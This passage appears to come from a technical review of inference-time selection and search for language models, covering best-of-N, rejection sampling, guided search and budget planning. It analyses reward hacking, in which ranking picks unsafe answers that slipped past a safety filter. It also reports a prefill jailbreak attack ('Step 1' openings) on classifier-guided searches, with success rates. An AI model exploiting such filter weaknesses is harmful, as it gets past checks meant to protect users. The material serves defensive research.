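Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Each draw has a 39% chance of producing a safe answer that passes the check and a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer that passes. Otherwise, the answer fails. Safe passing answers have a true quality of 0.8, and their ranking scores are centered on that value with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe passing answers have a true quality of 0.2, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 8,192 draws, the expected number of passing answers that score above 1.8 is about 4.5 for unsafe answers and 0.001 for safe ones.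 The probability that the top-ranked passing answer is unsafe is therefore at least 98.8%.

In the simulation, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When Wachi and colleagues gave the unsafe answers the same standard deviation as the safe ones, unsafe selections disappeared by 32 draws, because the safe answers' higher quality then decided the ranking. When the unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, 69.7% of selections were unsafe at 8,192 draws. With the same filter, more draws can therefore make the system safer or far more dangerous, depending on the ranking score.

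### Two reward models, one filter

The experiment with 714 harmful requests, described earlier for a single draw, also tested real reward models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers per request, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked those that passed, once with a reward model called Beaver and once with another called Skywork. In another test, they kept Beaver but replaced the filter with ShieldGemma 2B. All of these models are older and fairly small. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to label the selected answers as safe or unsafe.

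The last two columns split the rate at 256 draws into its two causes, apart from rounding.

| Filter and ranking | Unsafe, 1 draw | Unsafe, 256 draws | No safe answer passed | An unsafe answer outranked the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

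With 256 draws, nearly every prompt had at least one safe answer that passed, so the ranking caused most of the unsafe selections. Beaver gave its highest scores to unsafe answers more often than Skywork did. Both reward models scored the same answers, with the same filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so only the ranking can explain why the rate of unsafe selections rose for one and fell for the other.

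The unsafe rates exclude prompts for which no answer passed the filter. With ShieldGemma as the filter, these were 14% of prompts with one draw but 1.3% with 256. More draws therefore bring in difficult prompts, which can raise the unsafe rate even without ranking. Choosing at random among the answers that passed measures this effect. With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, ranking by Beaver gave a higher unsafe rate than choosing at random, and the gap grew with more draws.

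The increases are much smaller than the one in the simulation. The increase with ShieldGemma was 2.7 points, and the two rates had standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points, so it only weakly supports the Llama Guard result. The decline with Skywork might not continue beyond 256 draws, because larger samples reach scores that were rare in this experiment.

As N grew, the Beaver reward model's scores for the selected answers rose, but GPT-5 mini's ratings, which penalized unsafe and useless answers, fell. A designer tracking only the reward model's scores would have missed this decline.

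### Random choice among the survivors

Choosing at random among the answers that pass avoids this amplification. The choice then depends only on the pass/fail signal, so on a given prompt the chance of an unsafe answer does not change with the number of draws. In the simulation, that chance is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%.

Random choice ignores helpfulness, so in the cleaning example it would return the refusal a third of the time. A designer can recover some helpfulness by adding a pass/fail check for usefulness and choosing at random among the answers that pass both checks. Suppose 1% of the answers that pass the safety check are unsafe, and the usefulness check passes 90% of the unsafe answers but only 50% of the safe ones. The unsafe share rises to 1.8% and stays there however large N is. A graded usefulness score that ranked the same unsafe answers highest could raise that share toward 100% as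 N grows.

### Limiting the departure from random choice

Wachi and colleagues propose a compromise between ranking and random choice. They take the cautious weighting that Huang and colleagues developed for best-of-N and apply it to the answers that pass the filter. The system first caps extreme ranking scores. It then gives each survivor the weight

max(0, (score − cutoff)/β)

and draws one survivor at random in proportion to the weights. The cutoff is whatever value makes the weights average 1. For the three answers to the cleaning question that pass the filter, the probabilities are:

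| β | Refusal | Warning about one pair | List of dangerous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A large β comes close to random choice, and a small one is the same as plain ranking.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let e be the unsafe share among passing answers. Weighting changes that share by the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it is unsafe, counted as 1 or 0. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)) for being unsafe and at most √(R/β) for the weights, where R is the range of the capped scores. Therefore

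probability of an unsafe selection ≤ e + √(R/β) × √(e(1 − e)),

for any number of draws.

The bound can be very loose. In the simulation, e is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, which gives a bound of 34%. The measured unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. The choice of β still matters. With 8,192 draws, the unsafe rate was 4.2% at β = 0.1 and 15.2% at β = 0.02.

A version of Sriraman and Block's rule gives a tighter guarantee by choosing at random from the top-scoring half of the survivors. Even if all the unsafe survivors are in that half, each one's chance of selection only doubles, so the unsafe rate is at most 2e. In the simulation, this limit is 5%.

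Neither rule removes unsafe answers that passed the filter. Both also limit the ranking when it favors safe answers, as happened with Skywork. With 256 draws, the cautious weighting returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. With Beaver, the cautious weighting kept the rate closer to that of random choice. A designer could label some passing answers to see whether a reward model scores safe or unsafe ones higher, but a modest sample contains few of the very high scores that determine which answer is chosen when N is large. Limiting the ranking is most useful as a precaution when there is little such evidence.

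### Other ways to curb over-optimization

Some methods address the same weakness in a graded score without a separate safety check. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs a sample of answers with both ranking scores and true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the number of candidates, N, at which average true quality stops rising and more selection begins to do harm. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. In one test with a small, older model, the researchers made the ranking misleading for the top 5% of answers. Beyond about 50 draws, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N.

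As N grows, average true quality can rise, fall and then rise again. This contradicts a theorem HedgeTune relies on, which says that average true quality has at most one peak or trough, whatever the true reward. Suppose that, in order of increasing score, the first 50% of answers are wrong, the next 45% right, the next 4.99% wrong and the last 0.01% right. Best-of-N is then right 45% of the time with one draw, 74% with five, 2% with a hundred and almost always with 100,000. In practice, stopping near five draws would still be sensible, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best N overall.

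HedgeTune is of little use with a pure pass/fail signal. It assumes that no two answers share a score, and extra draws never reduce accuracy on any prompt where the check passes good answers at least as often as bad ones. Soft best-of-N would sometimes return a failed candidate when a passing one was available. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between score and KL divergence. With a pass/fail signal, however, ordinary best-of-N already achieves that tradeoff exactly.

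*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of caution to each prompt. The method compares how far each of the top K scores falls below the maximum of 1. If these gaps differ by large factors, it uses weights that rise roughly in proportion to the score, much like the cautious weighting above. If the gaps are nearly equal, it uses exponential weights, which favor the highest scores more strongly. In tests on math and multiple-choice questions, with small, older models and up to 1,024 draws, it was more accurate than a method that was always cautious and avoided the decline that best-of-N often showed.

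They warn that a score with several peaks can mislead the method. For example, suppose there are 16 candidates, K is 4, and every score is either 0.98 or 0.02. If two candidates have the high score, the gaps differ by a factor of 49, and with the settings from one of their experiments the method is almost as cautious as it can be. If five have the high score, the gaps are all equal, and the method switches to its most aggressive setting, even though only the number of passing candidates has changed. If the scores are exactly 1 and 0, the formula divides by zero whenever a candidate passes.

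Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unusual answers from the reward score, calculating it separately for each answer. They argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because such limits hold back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their penalty depends on what the second network learns to predict. With 512 candidates on GSM8K, accuracy was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's internal features, but 74.9% when it predicted those of a random network. A test suite has no such features, so the method may be harder to apply to one.

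Unlike the other methods, this penalty could still improve selection when the check reports only pass or fail, because it breaks ties in favor of typical answers. But it then ranks the answers that passed, with the same danger as any other such ranking. It would help if the answers that pass by mistake are unusual, but do harm if the generator often repeats a mistake that the check misses.

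## Step-by-step search when the check comes only at the end

Best-of-N and rejection sampling finish every candidate, even one with a fatal mistake in its first line. Step-by-step search is meant to drop such candidates early, but a check that comes only at the end gives no information about a half-written answer. Half a program usually doesn't run, and an answer key is useless until there is a final answer. The search therefore needs another way to judge unfinished work.

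### The value of a partial answer

The *value* of a partial answer is the probability that the finished answer will pass if the generator continues from there. An empty answer has a value of s, the acceptance rate. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The value of any unfinished answer is the average of the values after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the generator is to take that step.

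Take the generator that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, with an exact check. Suppose it works in two steps, first choosing a method and then carrying it out:

| First step | Probability | Value after this step | Right answers by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count both sets of multiples | 60% | 0.50 | 30% |
| List all the numbers | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |

The empty answer has a value of 0.4. A guided sampler multiplies the probability of each next step by the ratio of the new value to the old one. The first method then has probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.4, or 75%, and the second has 0.4 × 0.25/0.4, or 25%. A right continuation has a value of 1, so in the second step its probability becomes 0.5 × 1/0.5 after the first method and 0.25 × 1/0.25 after the second, both 100%. The sampler therefore always returns a right answer, and it uses the two methods in a three-to-one ratio, as rejection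 sampling does.

The same holds for any number of steps because the intermediate values cancel. If V₀ is the value of the empty answer and Vₙ the value of the finished one, the ratios multiply to

V₁/V₀ × V₂/V₁ × … × Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁ = Vₙ/V₀.

A passing answer y therefore has probability g(y)/s, and a failing answer has probability zero. This is the rejection-sampling distribution.

To apply the weights, a system can propose one step at a time and accept it with a probability proportional to the ratio, so that it discards single steps instead of whole answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can save an exponential amount of work. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and any mistake makes the answer fail. Only about one answer in a million passes, so rejection sampling needs about a million answers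 to find one that does. With exact values, the guided sampler needs two proposals per step on average, or 40 in all.

### Estimating values when passes are rare

Exact values are rarely available. They can be estimated by finishing the partial answer many times and counting the passes, or by training a *process reward model*, which scores unfinished answers. Papers use this term for two kinds of score. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a process reward model as an estimate of the value. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) calls that a value model, and uses "process reward model" for a model that predicts whether each step is correct. The two scores can differ. In the counting problem, for example, listing all the numbers is a correct first step, but it leads to the right answer only a quarter of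 the time.

When passes are rare, both ways of estimating values take a lot of computation. If a partial answer has a value of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 100 completions contains no pass 90% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and the search drops a partial answer that could have succeeded. In the other 10% of batches, the estimate is at least ten times too high. Estimating one partial answer's value to within 20% would take about 100,000 completions.

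Training a model spreads this computation over many prompts, but the training data still has to contain passes. Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 solutions for each training problem in MATH, so most problems with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 would contribute only failures. The usual training objective is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On such a problem, always predicting zero gives an average error of 0.001, and always predicting the true rate gives 0.000999. Because these errors are nearly equal, the model learns little about the difference between a small chance and none, and it has to learn about hard problems mainly from easier ones.

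### How small errors grow

If the estimated ratio is 2% too high at each of 100 steps, the resulting answer gets 1.02^100, or about 7.2, times as much weight as it should. With 500 steps, the factor is about 20,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which an answer is a string of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and passes if it contains no c. Suppose the estimated value is exact except that it is 2% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The guided sampler never writes a c, so every answer passes, but it writes slightly too many a's. After 100 letters, a string of only a's is 7.2 times as likely as a string of only b's, although the two should be equally likely.

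These errors don't cancel, because the sampler has to rescale the ratios at every step. Each estimate appears once as a new value and once as an old one, so the errors would cancel if the sampler used the ratios unchanged. But the probabilities of the available next steps have to add up to 1, and with wrong values the ratios don't produce that total.

Errors in a score for the whole answer do not build up this way. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that if the logarithm of such a score is off by a bounded amount, the answer's weight is off by a bounded factor. For example, if every finished answer's score is within 2% of its true value and is used directly as the answer's weight, the relative probability of any two answers changes by at most about 4%, however long they are.

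Estimates can also lag by a step. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimated value reflects every step except the latest. All next steps then look equally good, so the sampler behaves as if it had no guidance. The estimate does reveal a mistake one step later, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use this information.

### What different searches do with a wrong value

*Beam search* extends each partial answer in several ways at every step, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. With exact values and a pass/fail check, this always finds a passing answer if one exists and the search considers every possible next step. The value of a partial answer is an average of the values of its next steps, so at least one next step has a value as high or higher. The best value therefore never falls, and it reaches 1 by the end. This argument can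 fail when rewards are graded. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which one first step leads to a tiny but certain reward, and the other to an even smaller chance of the full reward. The first has twice the value, so beam search ends with the tiny reward unless the beam is extremely wide. Sampling in proportion to value gets at least a third of the full reward on average.

Beam search permanently discards a good partial answer if a wrong value scores it too low. It also loses variety even when the values are right. In the counting example, a beam of one always chooses the first method, which raises the probability of that right answer from 30% to 100%, a factor of 3.3. Rejection sampling could raise it by a factor of at most 1/p, or 2.5, so beam search can exceed the earlier limit on untested side effects.

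*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of partial answers over many rounds. In each round it follows a path through the tree, favoring steps that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. It then adds a new step, estimates the outcome by finishing the answer or using a model, and updates the average score of every partial answer on the path. Outcomes from an exact check on finished answers gradually correct a wrong estimate, though the search may waste many draws first. When passes are rare, almost every outcome is zero and provides little information. If a model supplies the outcomes instead, its errors enter the averages. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a reward model accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for this kind of search.

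*Particle methods* also keep a fixed number of partial answers, called particles, but choose among them at random. *Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* extends every particle by one step and weights it by the ratio of its new estimated value to its old one. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so some particles are copied and others disappear. "Twisted" refers to the use of estimated future success in the weights. Suppose three of five particles for the counting problem start with the first method and have a weight of 1.25 each, while the other two start with the second and have a weight of 0.625 each. Each new particle then has a 75% chance of using the first method.

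An overrated particle can fill the set with its own copies, and an underrated one can vanish, but using more particles makes both less likely. Golowich and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the error is proportional to the number of steps divided by the square root of the number of particles, so an answer twice as long needs four times as many particles for the same guarantee. If values can be wrong by a constant factor, any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as answers get longer. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) finds that looking ahead gives the best possible weights, but continuing each particle to see where it leads takes extra computation.

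*Backtracking* lets the search undo a step. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, moves at random through the tree of partial answers. It weights each possible next step by the generator's probability of that step times the estimated value after it, and it weights a step back by the estimated value of the current partial answer. An inflated value makes the search more likely to enter a partial answer but also more likely to back out of it, and over many moves the two effects cancel exactly. If the check on finished answers is exact, VGB therefore approaches the rejection-sampling distribution even when the intermediate values are wrong.

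In the counting example, suppose the estimated value after listing the numbers is 0.5 instead of 0.25. A sampler that only moves forward then uses the first method 60% of the time instead of 75%. VGB would return to 75% if it ran long enough. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues saved time by stopping at the first finished answer. Doing the same in this example would give 69%.

Wrong values still make VGB slower. If they are off by up to a factor of two, the proven limit on the number of moves is 16 times as high as with exact values. The number of moves also grows at least with the square of the answer's length, and VGB must make them one after another, while particle methods can extend all their particles in parallel. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the same idea to continuous data instead of text. In a two-dimensional test, backtracking reached similar accuracy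 at every level of error but took longer when the errors were larger. A particle method stayed biased when the errors were large.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly on small language tasks. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small, old open model, had to write a sentence without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those of a sampler that only blocked forbidden tokens. Most of the improvements in their experiments required more computation.

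### Search against plain resampling in math

Yu and colleagues (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on math problems, using two older open models with seven billion parameters each. The table shows beam search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 finished answer | Value model, 32 finished answers | Step-correctness model, 1 finished answer | Step-correctness model, 32 finished answers |
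|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better when each method returned one finished answer, but worse when each returned 32. Its losses were largest on harder problems, where avoiding wasted draws would help most. On GSM8K, search with the step-correctness model was more than 20 points ahead with one answer and about 5 points behind with 32.

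The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished answers, not the same compute, which favors search. Beam search proposed eight next steps for every partial answer it kept, so each finished answer took about eight times as much text as an independent one. If a single answer has a 20% chance of being right, eight independent answers include a right one 83% of the time. At equal compute, search's early lead would therefore be smaller and might disappear, and its later losses would be larger.

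Most of the failures came from discarding valid partial answers. In 77 to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the search had valid partial answers at some step and kept none of them. The researchers identified valid partial answers by finishing each one 4 or 16 times, so they probably missed some that rarely lead to a correct answer. Choosing partial answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, made the search keep a valid one more often in every setting. On MATH, the improvement was 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the amount of randomness.

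*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise found that tree search did no better than best-of-N, despite generating many more tokens. The process reward model's scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. Methods that relied fully on the intermediate scores did worst. A version of Monte Carlo tree search that used only the scores of finished answers had the best average rank among the tree searches.

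Particle methods have done better. Golowich and colleagues compared best-of-32 with a 32-particle method on 500 MATH problems, running each method 100 times per problem. Both methods used a very small open Qwen2.5 model as the generator and the same process reward model to pick the final answer. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. But the process reward model had seven billion parameters, several times as many as the generator, and the particle method used it throughout the solution instead of only at the end, so the result doesn't show an advantage at equal compute.

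Better value estimates don't always make a particle method more accurate. Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the process reward model separated good partial answers from bad ones. On the ten problems they examined, sharper scores often raised accuracy, even though those scores matched the true values less well. They suspect that sharp scores remove wrong partial answers more effectively but also lose some of the right ones. This loss matters mainly when the goal is to keep the generator's variety rather than to find one right answer.

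Comparisons that match compute are less common. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. On two math and two programming benchmarks, the average score was 53.2 without selection, 55.5 with best-of-N and 57.5 with a particle method at the same compute. Both methods were guided by the model's own confidence, so the experiment shows that resampling partial answers can help, but it does not test resampling guided by an estimate of whether they will pass a final check. *Sampling for Quality* compared methods by total tokens on 82 HumanEval programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-N and an ordinary particle method both leveled off early, while a version of the particle method that also rewrote low-scoring partial answers kept improving.

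These results favor search mainly when the budget is small or the search keeps some randomness. With an exact final check and a large budget, independent draws are hard to beat, because a wrong estimate can't remove a good answer before the check.

### Why standard search did poorly on safety

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that standard search methods are less suited to safety than to math, even though a safety classifier can often judge an unfinished answer because harmful text may appear early. The attack forced Llama 3 8B, an older open model, to begin its answers to harmful requests with compliant words such as "Step 1". Llama Guard 3 1B scored the text that followed. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

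Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the computation needed for scoring. Best-of-N calls the safety model once per finished answer, while a tree search calls it for every continuation it considers. When they raised the number of continuations per partial answer in beam search from two to four, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. They add that math methods can also use agreement between final answers, which isn't available for open-ended safety prompts. The success rates in this test are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 prompts.

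A *multifurcation reward model* predicts a safety score for every possible next token in one call, whereas an ordinary process reward model needs a separate call for each token. The model is a version of Llama Guard 3 1B trained to predict, one token ahead, the original classifier's scores for about four million beginnings of conversations. Its predictions are unreliable for tokens that never appeared in the training data, so the search excludes those tokens. The search also considers only tokens to which the generator assigns a reasonably high probability, and it stores shared beginnings once to avoid repeated work.

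The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two full sets of harmful prompts, with equal compute for the four search and sampling methods.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 trillion operations to bring the attack's success rate on HEx-PHI down to about 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. The improvement is large, but the attack still worked on two in five prompts. Answers were also limited to 32 tokens, so any harm that would appear later wasn't counted. Both prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, so the results don't show whether the search causes needless refusals.

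The new model predicts how safe the text will look after one more token, not the probability that the finished answer will be safe. It also inherits the classifier's mistakes, and a search for high safety scores may find text that the classifier overrates. Wachi and colleagues proved their results on safety hacking only for independent draws, so their bounds don't show how often this happens in a tree search.

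### A guarantee of almost sure safety

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a search method whose ideal version is guaranteed to be safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The method gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model assigns each token a cost of zero or more, and the system tracks how much of the budget remains. Since costs are never negative, an answer that has used up its budget can't regain any of it.

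The method then looks for the way of writing answers that does best on the task, with an infinite penalty for any answer that uses up the budget. Any chance of such an answer would make the average penalty infinite. So if the best way of writing answers has a finite average penalty, it stays within the budget with probability 1.

The guarantee assumes that some way of writing answers has a finite average cost and that the system finds the best one. "Safe" means only that the total cost stays within the budget, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the cost model scores it too low. Rejection sampling with the same cost model and no limit on draws would also stay within the budget with probability 1, provided the generator can produce an answer within the budget. InferenceGuard can improve on this by searching more efficiently and giving more helpful answers.

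The working system only approximates the ideal, using beam search over blocks of tokens and a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. When costs are available only for finished answers, a small network predicts from the generator's internal state whether the answer will end within its cost budget and how well it will do on the task. Ji and colleagues trained this network on five sampled answers per prompt. If the search finds no safe continuation, the system blocks the tokens it has already tried at each position so that the next attempt differs.

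On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers and 100% of Beaver-7B-v3's stayed within the budget. Both are older open models, and only Beaver had prior safety training. The guarantee does not carry over to the working system, since about 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget. The same cost model guided the search and measured its success, so the test could not detect harmful answers whose cost the model had underestimated. Ji and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and have not established whether the guarantee would hold for them.

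## Setting the budget and threshold, and what to return when nothing passes

The system needs a maximum number of draws, a threshold for the check and something to return when no candidate passes. The right settings depend on how harmful a bad answer is compared with no answer.

### When a passing answer is worth returning

Count a good answer as a gain of 1, a bad answer as a loss of c and no answer as 0. If a passing answer is good with probability P, returning it gains P − c(1 − P) on average. This is positive when

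P > c/(1 + c).

The required precision is 50% at c = 1, 80% at c = 4 and 99% at c = 99.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing this rule into test instructions, so that a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a stated level. At a level of 75%, a mistake should lose 3 points, but the preprint prints 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, in which, at a level of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. The same paper adds that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right. A system that samples answers and checks them can estimate that chance from the check's measured error rates.

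In terms of odds, a passing answer is worth returning when its odds of being good exceed c. Since the check multiplies the generator's odds by t/f, the condition is

(t/f) × p/(1 − p) > c.

For the running example, with t = 0.9, f = 0.05 and c = 4, this means p must be above about 18%.

### Why a late pass is worth less

If p were known, every pass would be equally reliable, so, ignoring compute, either every attempt would be worth making or none would. In practice p is unknown, and each rejection lowers the estimate. The update multiplies the weight on each possible p by 1 − s, the probability of a rejection at that p, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

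The table uses the earlier mix, in which half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same check and c = 4. Its last column gives the average gain per prompt from allowing each attempt.

| Attempt | Estimated p before it | Chance that a pass here is right | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 86% | +0.081 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 80.4% | +0.003 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 72% | −0.036 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 62% | −0.054 |
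| 10 | 1.3% | 19% | −0.054 |

A small cap is best, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment with penalties for false passes. The system should stop after two attempts even if further draws took no time or compute. On average, it gains 0.08 per prompt with a cap of two and loses about 1.2 with a cap of 100. The 18% cutoff still applies, with the estimate in place of p, because the chances of a good pass and of a bad pass are both linear in p.

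The argument assumes that the check has the same error rates on every prompt. If the check is unusually strict on some prompts, several rejections may be due to that strictness rather than the prompt's difficulty, and a late pass can then be as reliable as an early one.

A system can also give up partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model abstains once the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. If the expected reward is known exactly, this rule does at least as well at every step as either finishing the answer or abstaining immediately. But the expected reward from continuing a partial answer is hard to estimate when passes are rare.

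### Stopping at the first pass

A later passing answer to the same prompt is no more likely to be right than the first, so a system that will return a passing answer can stop sampling as soon as it has one.

A graded score gives no such stopping point, because the next candidate may always score higher. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best so far is y. One more draw raises the best score by (1 − y)²/2 on average. If another draw is justified only by an expected gain above 0.02, the system should stop once y reaches 0.8. If any expected gain justifies another draw, it should never stop. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) analyzes a searcher who doesn't know which of two distributions the draws come from. Evidence for the worse distribution lowers the value of searching further, so the searcher should lower the cutoff or leave it unchanged.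 That advice suits a score that measures true quality. If the score is error-prone, poor early draws are also a reason to distrust a later high score.

Drawing past the first pass can still help a system that is allowed to abstain, because the extra draws show how hard the prompt is. In the mix above, if a candidate passes on the first draw and the next nine fail, its chance of being right falls from 86% to 19%. A candidate that passes on the tenth draw after nine failures also has a 19% chance, because the order of independent results doesn't matter. The table compares two policies at c = 4.

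| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average draws | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass, at most two draws | 35% | 7% | 58% | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Draw ten, answer only if at least three pass | 44% | 3% | 53% | 10 | 0.31 |

The second policy gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but it takes about six times as many draws. It also relies on knowing the mix of prompts and the check's error rates.

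Iyengar measured how much early stopping saves when only the number of solved tasks matters. Older open models generated solutions to competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and each problem's public tests served as the check. One unit of budget is one sample from a model with eight billion parameters.

| Budget per task | Solved by a fixed plan | Budget spent when stopping at the first pass | Solved when the savings go to other tasks |
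|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 93% | 7.8% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 85% | 11.6% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 75% | 16.0% |

Stopping early saved 5 to 25% of the budget and barely changed the number of tasks solved. The saving was smallest at low budgets, where few tasks passed before the budget ran out.

For the last column, the system used the saved budget on unsolved tasks. After each rejection, it updated its estimate for that task, then gave the next draw to the task and generator with the highest estimated chance of a correct pass per unit of budget. On average, this solved 0.56 percentage points more tasks than the fixed plan. Without switching generators, the gain was about 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from moving budget between tasks. The gains were small partly because most of the tasks were never solved by any generator. The results come from simulated draws at each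 task's measured rates, and the method ignores the risk that a false pass ends work on a task too soon.

### Planning the budget in advance

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses the generators, the number of draws, the number of judge calls and the threshold together. It uses a labeled pilot, usually with 32 candidates per calibration task, to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the check errs. It then predicts the success rate of every combination that fits the budget and picks the combination with the highest rate. On tasks outside the pilot, the best version of the planner for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight.

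Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget was too small for even one draw from Llama-3-70B. With a budget of 4, the planner took three draws from Llama-3-8B and solved 36% of the problems. Combining Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points on MATH. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models failed independently, but they tend to fail on the same problems.

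The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all options equally doesn't change their order. On CodeContests, its largest forecast error averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but its choices scored only 0.2 to 1.2 points below the best option. The pilot has to use the same generators as the final system. In a related forecasting test on software repair, every method badly underestimated the newer systems when the pilot was small and contained only the oldest ones.

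Pilots also add to the total cost. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) adds the costs of development, later updates and each query into one total, and notes that studies often leave some of these out. A pilot that costs as much as 10,000 draws and saves two draws per prompt recovers its cost only after 5,000 prompts.

### A threshold that depends on the number of draws

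A strict check rejects more good answers, but this matters less when there are more candidates to try. The table shows an invented example with p = 0.3, where returning no answer counts as a failure. The lenient threshold passes 95% of good candidates and 50% of bad ones, while the strict threshold passes 60% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones.

| Draws | No check | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
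|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **30%** | 28.5% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | **38.9%** | 31.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 44.1% | **49.2%** |
| 16 | 30% | 44.9% | **71.3%** |

Iyengar found this pattern on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. An older open agent with 32 billion parameters wrote the fixes, and a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With a single attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The planner used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

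These results treat a wrong fix and a missing fix as equally bad. If c is the harm of a wrong fix relative to the benefit of a right one, unfiltered fixes that are right 32.5% of the time are worth returning only when c is below 0.48. Even a single attempt may therefore need a strict check if a wrong fix does damage. If a wrong fix is no worse than a missing one, a threshold may be unnecessary, because from two attempts on, returning the fix with the highest estimated probability solved more faults than any threshold Iyengar tried.

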